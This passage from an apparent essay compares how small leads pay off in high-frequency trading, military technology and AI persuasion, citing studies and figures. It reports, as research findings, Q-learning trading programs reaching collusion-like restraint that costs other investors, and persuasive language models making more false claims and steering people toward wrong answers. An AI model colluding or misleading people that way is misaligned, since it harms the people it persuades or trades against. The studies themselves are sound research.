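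Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for about 85% of the losses, where a loss is the first message to fail in a race. The firm with the most wins came first in 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. The firm with the second-most wins came first in 18% and was the first loser in 27%. Over thousands of races, the leading firms' results were fairly even, much as step 3 of the argument implies for rivals near a ceiling. But firms outside this group won few races, and a difference in speed too small for a human to notice could be enough to keep them out.

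These outsiders also bore much of the cost of the races. They placed 58% of the offers taken in races but took only 20% themselves. Market makers recover such losses by charging everyone a little more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005% of the value of trading outside the races, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. An ordinary saver would hardly notice this, but it adds up for a large pension fund.

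### Does a tiny lead keep its reward?

Nine weeks is too short to tell whether leads last. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They measured how soon each firm sent a new order after someone traded against one of its waiting orders, and took its fastest times as its latency.

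The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for the five fastest firms fell much further, from over 1,280 microseconds to nearly the level of the fastest firm. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had shared it all, with no clear trend over the five years. If the value of a lead depended on its absolute size, revenue should have spread more evenly as the gap narrowed.

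A firm's rank was what predicted its revenue. The figures below adjust for differences in the firms' strategies and in the positions they held.

| Speed rank in a given month | Average revenue per day, in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|
| Fastest | 51,000 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 |
| Sixth or lower | 10,900 |

Baron and colleagues found that a firm's latency in microseconds had no reliable effect once they accounted for its rank. The fastest firms gained by reaching more of the opportunities first, not by earning more on each krona they traded.

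Better-run firms might be both faster and more profitable, without speed causing the higher profits. Two upgrades at the Stockholm exchange, in 2011 and 2012, allow a partial test of this. The exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data centre, and some firms made better use of them than others. Three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell. Revenue improved more at the firms that rose, but seven firms are too few to establish whether speed was the cause.

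The fastest firm can change from month to month, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether particular firms stayed ahead. Baron and colleagues therefore also compared each firm's revenue with its own earlier revenue. About 24% of a firm's distance from the average carried over from one day to the next, compared with 63% from one month to the next. Advantages that faded by three quarters every day would be gone after a month, so the firms probably differed in lasting ways, which luck obscured on single days but which showed over a month because the luck largely averaged out.

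The trading firm Virtu shows how well luck averages out over many trades. Its chief executive indicated that only 51% to 52% of its trades made money, yet its prospectus reported just one losing day in 1,238. About 11,000 independent trades a day would be enough to produce such a record if 51.5% of them made money and wins and losses were the same size.

Firms that had just started trading a stock were slower, earned less and were more likely to quit than established ones. In the first month, their daily chance of quitting was 1.4 percentage points higher, which alone would remove about a quarter of them within 21 trading days.

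Competing on speed is expensive, but Baron and colleagues also looked at the accounts of five high-frequency trading firms and found that the firms kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue after costs.

These results count against step 4, that an early lead loses its value. A tiny lead still earned a large reward for years after the gap in ability had almost disappeared. But the reward didn't compound as it can in the RAND model. The average firm's revenue did not clearly grow, because a faster firm can only take a larger share of the existing opportunities. A firm also keeps its lead only while it stays fastest, since a slightly faster rival can take most of the reward.

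### Predictions lose value when others learn them

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 methods from 80 academic studies for predicting which shares would do best. One method relies on momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For most of the methods, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the method ranked highest and betting against the fifth that it ranked lowest.

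These strategies earned an average of 0.58% a month during the years the original studies covered. Their returns were 26% below that average between the end of those years and publication, and 58% below it after publication.

The first fall probably reflects luck in the original results, because researchers who test many ideas will find some that worked by chance. Some traders may also have heard of the findings early, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the remaining decline of 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published studies. Trading in the shares concerned increased after publication, as did bets against the shares the studies had ranked lowest, which supports this explanation.

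Returns fell less when the shares were risky or hard to trade, which discourages other traders from copying the strategy. A strategy's remaining return is therefore partly compensation for the cost and risk of using it. Some return remained over the period after publication, which averaged 13 years, so public knowledge of an opportunity was not enough to eliminate it.

A prediction loses value when a second trader learns it, because both buy the same shares, the price rises sooner, and less profit is left for either. If a second trader instead matches the leader's speed, the prize stays the same size and the two take turns winning it. Prediction therefore fits step 4 much better than speed does, as long as rivals can find out what the leader knows.

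Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that competition can't completely remove the profits from trading on information if that information is costly to get. If prices already reflected everything there was to know, traders couldn't recover the cost of research. They would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect new information.

Suppose trading firms can make a total of $100 million a year by correcting wrong prices, each firm spends $5 million a year on research, and all firms share the gains equally. New firms will enter until there are 20, when each just covers its costs. A firm that can do the same research for $3 million still makes $2 million a year. Competition eliminates ordinary firms' profits, but the more efficient firm keeps its advantage until others can match its costs.

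### The Medallion fund

The best-known possible exception to the decay of trading strategies is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the company, Medallion earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, said of its approach, "We’re right 50.75 percent of the time", a remark that Aquilina and colleagues quote from Zuckerman's book.

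People dispute what Medallion's returns prove. The fund is closed to outsiders and doesn't publish its methods, so they can't check how much of the return came from better predictions and how much from cheap trading or borrowed money. If the figures are right, they are hard to attribute to luck. They don't contradict Grossman and Stiglitz, who expected costly private information to earn a return. McLean and Pontiff studied published strategies, whereas Renaissance keeps its strategies secret and makes its employees promise secrecy.

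Medallion also shows how a lasting lead can fail to compound. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Medallion has instead paid out its profits and stayed at around $10 billion, because larger trades would move prices against it. Renaissance's much larger funds for outside investors have done far worse, and lost money in 2020 while Medallion reportedly gained 76%. In the earlier model of a lead, the feedback from one year's gain to the next is weak once a fund is as large as its opportunities can support, even if nobody copies it.

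### Rivals that share the profits

The competitors discussed so far tried to take money from one another. Traders with the same information can earn more as a group if they trade less, because heavy buying pushes up the price they all pay.

Suppose four traders know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit any of them buys raises the price by $1. If each buys the amount that is most profitable given what the others buy, each buys 2 units. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $2 per unit, or $4 each. If each buys only 1.25 units, the price rises by $5 and each makes $6.25. But if one trader buys 3.125 units while the others still buy 1.25, that trader makes $9.77 and the others make $3.91 each. The four therefore earn more by buying less only if something stops each of them from buying more.

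Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would develop such restraint on their own. They simulated a market in which some traders have private information and prices respond to everyone's orders. Yang's (2025) discussion of the paper explains that the informed traders were programs using Q-learning, a method that continually updates estimates of how profitable each action is in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they still ended up earning more than they would have under competition.

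Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which this happens. In the first, each program holds back while price movements look normal, but trades aggressively after a suspicious one. The threat of this response makes it costly to stop holding back. It works when many other investors trade without much regard to information and there is little random trading, so that an unusual price probably means a rival has bought more than its share.

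Under other conditions, the programs avoid trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learn. A program tries it, loses money because of random price movements, and rarely tries it again. If all the programs give up on aggressive trading, they all benefit, though none of them is deterring the others.

Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in a Bloomberg column, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). Brown argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and the paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. That matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law. But the profits are the same whether or not we call it collusion, and other investors bear the cost because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

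The programs' shared profits resemble a series of draws, but they don't depend on any program having reached a ceiling on skill. In the first case, more capable programs might better detect and punish a rival that stops cooperating, which would make the arrangement more stable. In the second case, a better learner would discover that aggressive trading is profitable and take money from the rest, so improvement could end the equality instead of producing it. These results come from simulations with one kind of learning program, while real markets have traders who use many methods and can enter when they see high profits.

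### Language models as traders

Developers have also begun testing language models as traders. In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Only one of the other four made a profit.

This contest can't establish a ranking of the models, because each model traded one account for a short time in a very volatile market. If the value of an account typically moves by 5% a day, luck alone gives its result a standard deviation of about 20% over 17 days, so two equally good models could easily finish 20 or 30 percentage points apart. The results also depended on the instructions and market data that Nof1 supplied, not just on the models.

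In 2025 the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira ran a more controlled test, a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another through an order book. The models kept to the trading styles in their instructions, such as buying cheap shares or following trends, and the market had both bubbles and periods when prices moved towards the shares' real value. He warned that models given similar instructions may act alike. If thousands of investors used the same model in the same way, they would tend to buy the same shares at the same time, which would erode their profits much as publication does.

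### What a change in the rules would do

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. Orders that arrived during the same interval would count as simultaneous.

Such an auction would make a small lead in speed nearly worthless. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival gains only if news arrives so late in the interval that its order reaches the auction in time and the rival's doesn't. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens for about one piece of news in 10,000. Like the draw margin in chess, the interval sets how large a lead must be to change the result.

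In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the offer at $100.02. If the offer was still there at the auction, the other firms would have to compete on price. A firm that bid $100.05 could lose the shares to one that bid $100.06, and so on until the price was close to $100.10. Most of the $80 that went to the fastest firm under continuous trading would go to the market maker.

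Aquilina and colleagues estimate that rules which eliminated latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, not counting exchange fees. Under batch auctions, a firm with better predictions than its rivals would still have an advantage, since it could bid more accurately. Traders would have to wait up to a tenth of a second, which matters little to those who aren't competing on speed.

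Firms that profit from continuous trading have good reason to oppose such a change. So do their suppliers, including exchanges, which charge for fast data feeds and for space near their computers. The fastest firms can spend part of their income defending the rules that make speed valuable, which chess players cannot do between games.

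## Does better military technology give a lasting advantage over a near-equal opponent?

A loss affects the next contest far more in war than in trading or chess, because an army that loses a battle has fewer soldiers and weapons for the next one. A trading firm that loses a race can enter another a minute later with its computers intact. But being first with a better weapon gives a lasting advantage only if weapon quality decides battles and the rival needs a long time to match or counter it.

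### How much quality makes up for numbers?

During the First World War, M. Osipov in Russia and Frederick Lanchester in Britain independently worked out a simple model of modern battle. Let *A* and *B* be the number of tanks on each side, and *a* and *b* the number of enemy tanks that each of them destroys per minute. Then:

change in *A* per minute = −*bB*

change in *B* per minute = −*aA*

In this model, *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, a result called Lanchester's square law. Side A wins if the difference is positive, and side B wins if it is negative. Numbers matter more than quality because only the numbers are squared.

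Suppose 100 tanks fight 200, and each of the 200 destroys 0.01 enemy tanks per minute. The smaller side then loses two tanks per minute, or 2% of its force. For the larger side to also lose 2%, or four tanks, each of the 100 must destroy 0.04 tanks per minute. A force outnumbered two to one therefore needs tanks that are four times as effective to be evenly matched. If its tanks are only twice as effective, it loses, and the larger side has about 141 tanks left.

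In the model, any advantage, however small, leads to a win rather than a draw. If each side has 100 tanks and one side's tanks are 10% more effective, that side wins a fight to the finish with 30 tanks left. Each tank the weaker side loses reduces its firepower, so a small advantage grows during the battle.

The square law assumes that every tank can see and hit every enemy tank, that crews switch targets as soon as they destroy one, and that nobody retreats or gets reinforcements. If soldiers fight one at a time in a narrow pass, or both sides fire blindly into the area where the enemy is hiding, the numbers are no longer squared. A side outnumbered two to one then needs to be only twice as effective per soldier to match the enemy.

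Many real battles fit neither version well. Analysts found that the equations poorly matched daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes during the Second World War. Commanders hold troops in reserve, and most armies stop fighting long before they lose their last tank. The US Army still uses modified versions in many of its simulations, but these versions need an estimate of each weapon's effectiveness, which depends heavily on how both sides fight.

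### Weapons and skill in the Gulf War

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick 1967 victory. Many people credited advanced technology. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that the technology worked so well only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes and the attackers were skilled enough to exploit them.

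The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's heat-sensing sights or newest armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with its best tank, the M1A1, almost always lose to a practised opponent with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that were the best Iraq had.

Biddle examines a battle on 26 February, when an American regiment advancing through a sandstorm ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which showed where they were and did not stop shells. Their forward observers gave no warning, and many crews apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. They attacked with 68 vehicles, so under the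 square law each American vehicle would have been about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one.

Researchers built a computer simulation of the battle and refought it with different equipment and different mistakes.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning, as in 1991 | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions only | About 2 |
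| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Both | 16 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No heat-sensing sights or control of the air | Both | 40 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake in the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target, so long-range sights can't find it before then. If the 86 vehicles were the whole simulated Iraqi force, the square law puts the Americans' advantage in effectiveness at about 28 to 1 when the Iraqis made both mistakes and roughly 1 to 1 when they made neither, even though the American tanks were the same in both cases.

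The attackers needed skill too. Even with 1991 technology and the Iraqis making both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles when they arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation.

Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little between equally skilled ones. That seems to support step 3 of the argument from chess, which says that rivals' results become equal near the ceiling. Yet in the simulation, a single remaining mistake was enough to destroy the defenders. Strong chess players rarely make mistakes large enough to lose a level game, but better weapons allow smaller mistakes to destroy an army. Two very capable armies could therefore be evenly matched until one of them made such a mistake.

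Other analysts disagreed with Biddle about the cause. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough. One of his examples was the battle of Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at close range but could not stop the M1A1. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasized the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was.

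Biddle replies in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that the Iraqis there were far from skilled. At least 76 T-72s managed between four and 11 hits, though these destroyed four M1A1s. Biddle also says that Press answers an easier question, because many people expected a one-sided victory and were surprised only by how small the coalition's losses were. But Press's question matters more for working out who wins. The evidence from 73 Easting shows that Iraqi mistakes kept coalition losses low, but not that the coalition would have lost the war against a better army.

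The simulation also models only one battle. It assumed the Iraqis performed to American standards except for the listed mistakes, so the case in which they made neither mistake approximates a near-equal opponent with older equipment. No real war has provided the same test between armies with the latest weapons.

### How long until a rival has the same weapon?

A rival's first equivalent weapon may come decades before it has as many as the leader. The table gives both delays for four weapons.

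| Weapon | Leader's first | Rival's first | Delay | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with all big guns | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Under 3 years | Never; 16 to Britain's 28 at Jutland in 1916 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Late 1970s, after more than 30 years |
| Laser-guided bomb | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | About 7 years | Not by 2015, when Russia still dropped mostly unguided bombs in Syria |
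| Modern stealth fighter | United States (F-22), 2005 | China (J-20), 2016 | 11 years | Between 2022 and 2024, after 17 to 18 years |

The measured delay depends on the chosen starting point. Counting from 1983, when the United States had the F-117 stealth attack aircraft in service, would make the delay in the last row 33 years. A rival's first equivalent is also not always equal in every respect. SMS Nassau, Germany's answer to HMS Dreadnought, still had piston steam engines, while the British ship had turbines.

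*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) treats the German response as a case of easy imitation. Britain lost its lead in quality within a few years, and by 1916 Germany matched or surpassed it in armour, guns and instruments for aiming them. At Jutland, the main naval battle of the war, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit. But Britain kept its lead in numbers throughout the war. Under the square law, a fleet outnumbered 28 to 16 needs ships about three times as effective to match its opponent. Germany sank more ships than it lost, but Britain kept control of the North Sea.

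Britain also damaged its own position by building the Dreadnought, because the ship made every older battleship obsolete and Britain had more of those than any other country. *Military Strategy Magazine* uses the phrase "Dreadnought effect" for innovations that do the most harm to the innovator's own dominant weapons. A leader that introduces such an innovation may have to win the arms race again with a smaller head start.

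Equal numbers mattered much less with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had about an eighth as many warheads as the United States. An eight-to-one lead would be overwhelming in Lanchester's model, but even a few bombs on American cities would have been a catastrophe. Nuclear war thus has something like a large draw margin, because a side that is far behind can still deny its opponent a victory worth having.

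### Is advanced hardware becoming harder to copy?

According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. An armed force may have to retrain its people, change its plans and take power away from officers who built their careers on the old methods. If a weapon is expensive but fits existing habits, rich rivals adopt it quickly, as Germany did with the new battleship. If it requires a different kind of organisation, even the inventor can fall behind. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan went further in building fleets around carriers.

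Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are difficult to copy, disputing Horowitz's view that specific technologies are not. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Small errors can be fatal, and much of the knowledge of how to avoid them is tacit. People learn it through experience and can't fully write it down, so even a complete set of stolen plans would not include it.

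The original maker can lose this knowledge too. When the United States needed more of a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of how the material had been made, and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million.

China's J-20 stealth fighter took about 20 years to develop, as long as the American F-22, even though imitation was supposed to be easy. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2019 the J-20's intended engines did not work reliably, and Gilli and Gilli concluded that China would not erode the American lead any time soon.

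Later events fit their explanation of why copying is slow better than they fit their forecast. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, reports that new J-20s use Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. About 50 J-20s existed at the end of 2019. One specialist estimates that China had received around 500 by mid-2026, and the think tank RUSI expects about 1,000 in service by 2030. The United States has 185 F-22s and can't easily build more, because restarting production would have cost about $10 billion even in 2017, six years after it stopped.

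China has not overtaken the United States in total stealth fighters, because the Americans also have hundreds of F-35s. But an American general predicted in 2025 that by 2027 China would outnumber American forces five to three in these aircraft west of the international date line. Under the square law, each American aircraft would then need to be 2.8 times as effective as a Chinese one for the two sides to be even.

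It is unclear whether the American F-22 is much better than China's J-20, and the two aircraft have never fought. CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* says that the J-20 is believed to meet the usual definition of a fifth-generation fighter, the class that includes the F-22. An American air commander said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over". That judgment calls for caution, because a long-time observer writing for the Lowy Institute says that people have generally underestimated the pace of China's military modernisation. China has since shown two designs for the generation after the J-20.

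### Countering a weapon is often quicker than copying it

A rival can reduce the value of an aircraft carrier without building one. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, puts this objection to the two researchers, noting that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less and the newest American carrier over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepts that countermeasures are often cheaper but replies that both sides can use them. China also builds its own carriers and stealth fighters, which suggests it doesn't think missiles are enough.

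Gilli was less accurate about drones. He said in the same interview that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because the drones of the time were vulnerable to basic countermeasures. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were using drones in enormous numbers. The drones were still vulnerable, but many were cheap enough that both sides could afford to lose them.

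The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a countermeasure can work. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a committee of the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. After six weeks of Russian jamming, it hit 6% of the time. At roughly $100,000 a shell, the cost of a hit rose from about $140,000 to $1.7 million.

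Jamming then lost some of its value. Both sides made drones that switch radio frequencies, and in 2024 Russia began to use drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. Ukraine was using its own fibre-optic drones in large numbers within about a year. Soldiers responded by hanging nets over roads and shooting drones down.

In a contest like this, the rate of improvement matters more than any one device. If a new device works for six weeks and a side introduces one every 12 weeks, it has an advantage half the time. A side that introduces one every six weeks always has an advantage, even though each device still works for only six weeks. Some advantages last longer, because they take longer to counter. Updating a jammer may require only new software, but a country without enough air-defence missiles may need years to build the factories to make them.

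The war also offers some support for the argument from chess. With both sides adapting quickly, neither found a weapon that broke the deadlock for long. In 2024 Russia took only about 0.7% of Ukraine's territory. But unlike a draw in chess, a deadlock in war uses up people, money and equipment, and the side that runs out first can still lose.

### Air battles against strong and weak opponents

On 7 May 2025 Indian and Pakistani fighters fought at long range across their border. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-made Rafale. India later admitted losing aircraft without saying how many, and the two countries' claims still conflict.

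The fighting shows that Chinese equipment can work in combat against a modern Western fighter. It doesn't show that the J-10 is the better aircraft, because the result also depended on missiles, radar, data links between aircraft, and what each side's pilots were allowed to attack. If every loss were equally likely to fall on either side, the first two would fall on the same side half the time. India's military chief said India corrected its tactical mistakes and was flying all its types of jet again two days later. On 10 May, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases.

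The United States and Israel have had much more one-sided success over Iran. EurAsian Times (2026) contrasts their earlier operations there with Russia's failure to win control of the air over Ukraine, and infers that decisive air power wins wars quickly. But the contrast reflects differences between the opponents at least as much as the value of air power. Iran entered the war of 2026 with an air force made up largely of aircraft bought before its 1979 revolution. Success against Iran is evidence of what a large lead can do against a weaker state, but it is a poor guide to a war with China. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* assesses that both countries, and China in particular, now pose a greater threat to Western air power than they did in 2020.

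### Will a military lead in AI last?

Horowitz applies research on military innovation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He regards AI as an enabling technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, with many uses besides weapons. If companies continue to lead its development and military uses stay similar to civilian ones, he expects AI to spread quickly and first-mover advantages to be hard to keep. CNAS (2015) similarly expects many of the changes in war to come from existing technologies spreading to more countries. Cheap drones have since brought about many such changes in Ukraine.

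*Engines of Power* uses the history of electricity to argue that the advantage lasts longer. Electricity took many decades to spread through the armed forces, and the countries that gained most had strong electrical industries, plenty of skilled people and good infrastructure. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of the technology. Britain, with a stronger industry, became a leader in military electrification. On this view, a country could copy a rival's best AI model and still take decades to use AI as widely as its rival.

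Gilli and Gilli also expect imitation to remain difficult, because an autonomous weapon combines complex software with complex hardware. Their argument is strongest for something like an unmanned fighter and weaker for a program that analyses photographs, which an army could run on ordinary computers.

Doubts about how useful AI will be in war apply to both sides of this disagreement. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that successful commercial AI systems depend on favourable institutions that may be missing in war, where the situation is complex and uncertain. A delivery company can learn from millions of similar journeys, but an army may have no data on the war it is about to fight, and its enemy will try to mislead it. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a better model does not remove these problems. If they limit what AI can do in battle,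 a large lead in AI might give only a small military advantage.

These predictions are based mostly on evidence from older technologies, because no near-equal opponents have yet fought a war in which AI was the main difference between them. The predictions also concern different things a rival would have to match. A rival might copy an AI model quickly but need several years to build weapons around it and even longer to reorganise its forces.

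AI could also make production more important by letting each soldier control more weapons. Suppose two armies each have 100 drone operators and equally good software that lets one operator control ten drones. If one army can supply 1,000 drones and the other only 100, the second would need drones 100 times as effective to match the first under the square law. Copying its rival's software would not close that gap, and building more drone factories could take years.

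## Does skill at persuasion level off?

In battle each side acts directly on the other, whereas two campaigns competing for votes both act on voters, who have little time and already hold opinions. Persuasion might therefore level off because of the audience, however skilled the persuaders become.

To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to see a persuasive message or to be in a control group, then ask everyone how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the average answer is 60 among those who saw the message and 54 among the others, the message raised agreement by six points. Asking the same people again weeks later shows how much of the effect has lasted. Most of these experiments test a persuader without an opponent, so they can't show who would win if a rival argued the opposite to the same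 people.

### Bigger models and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages of roughly 200 words on ten US political issues. They tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of the model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it):

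effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(size)

Doubling a model's size adds 0.87 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9, so going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion helps as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models in the experiment, were not clearly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters or than human writers.

On a logarithmic curve, each further gain in persuasiveness takes a larger increase in model size, but the curve never stops rising, so its shape doesn't show an upper limit. The evidence for a limit comes from a simple score for whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was meant to support. Once the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and the best models already had full marks. The researchers put the ceiling for a single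 message at about 12 points, but they had not trained any of the models to persuade. The score also doesn't separate competent arguments from brilliant ones, so full marks don't show that nobody could write a better message.

### What makes a conversation persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was more persuasive than a message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The limit on how persuasive short messages could be was therefore partly due to their format. However, Argyle (2025) found no evidence that conversation did much better than one generic message, so the advantage may depend on how the AI uses the extra time.

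The UK experiments also compared ways of making the AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Giving the AI information about the listener | 0.4 |

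The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. For the third row, a model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about six points to nine, which matched the older GPT-4o. A rival with little computing power can therefore catch up with a much larger model, which fits the argument from chess, but it needs to know the technique and have data on which conversations persuaded people.

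The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a bot starts making things up when it runs out of accurate evidence. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion, because telling one model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. Combining the best model, instructions and training would give an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

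### AI against people who are paid to persuade

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one answer to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a person argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was 10 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3 when it argued for the right one, which many people would have chosen anyway.

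The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger opponents across 18,978 conversations. Random online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI models averaged 13.9 points, above the ceiling of about 10 that someone might have inferred from the human results alone.

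The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling of that number adds about 2.6 points.

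### How much of the limit lies in the audience?

An AI that sends 294 words in each of six or seven replies gives the listener about 1,900 words to read. At 240 words a minute, that takes eight minutes of a conversation that typically lasts 14. Doubling the number of claims at the same density would raise the reading time to 16 minutes. The AI could write the extra text instantly, so the listener's attention is the limit.

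The participants were also paid for their attention. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, expects that getting people to engage with these chatbots at all will be very hard outside experiments.

People's existing opinions also limit persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a leading candidate in three national elections. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved people about 10 points. A likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier.

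AEI puts the American effect at roughly four times that of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020, but the two effects were measured in different experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short campaign videos within a single experiment and found no evidence that the AI was more persuasive.

The models may also be improving more slowly. The 2026 models achieved 13.9 points, below the 15.9 that the earlier UK study estimated for the best combination of methods. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the two studies used different issues and control groups.

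Being best at changing opinions may not matter much for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to an AI. In one experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the AI to use facts, one of the best ways to change attitudes, was the least effective of eight instructions for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective raised it by 23.7 points. Across the versions tested, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing.

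### What happens when both sides have a good persuader?

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames, which are different ways of presenting an issue. A hate group's rally, for example, can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Two equally strong frames largely cancelled out when people saw both. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often.

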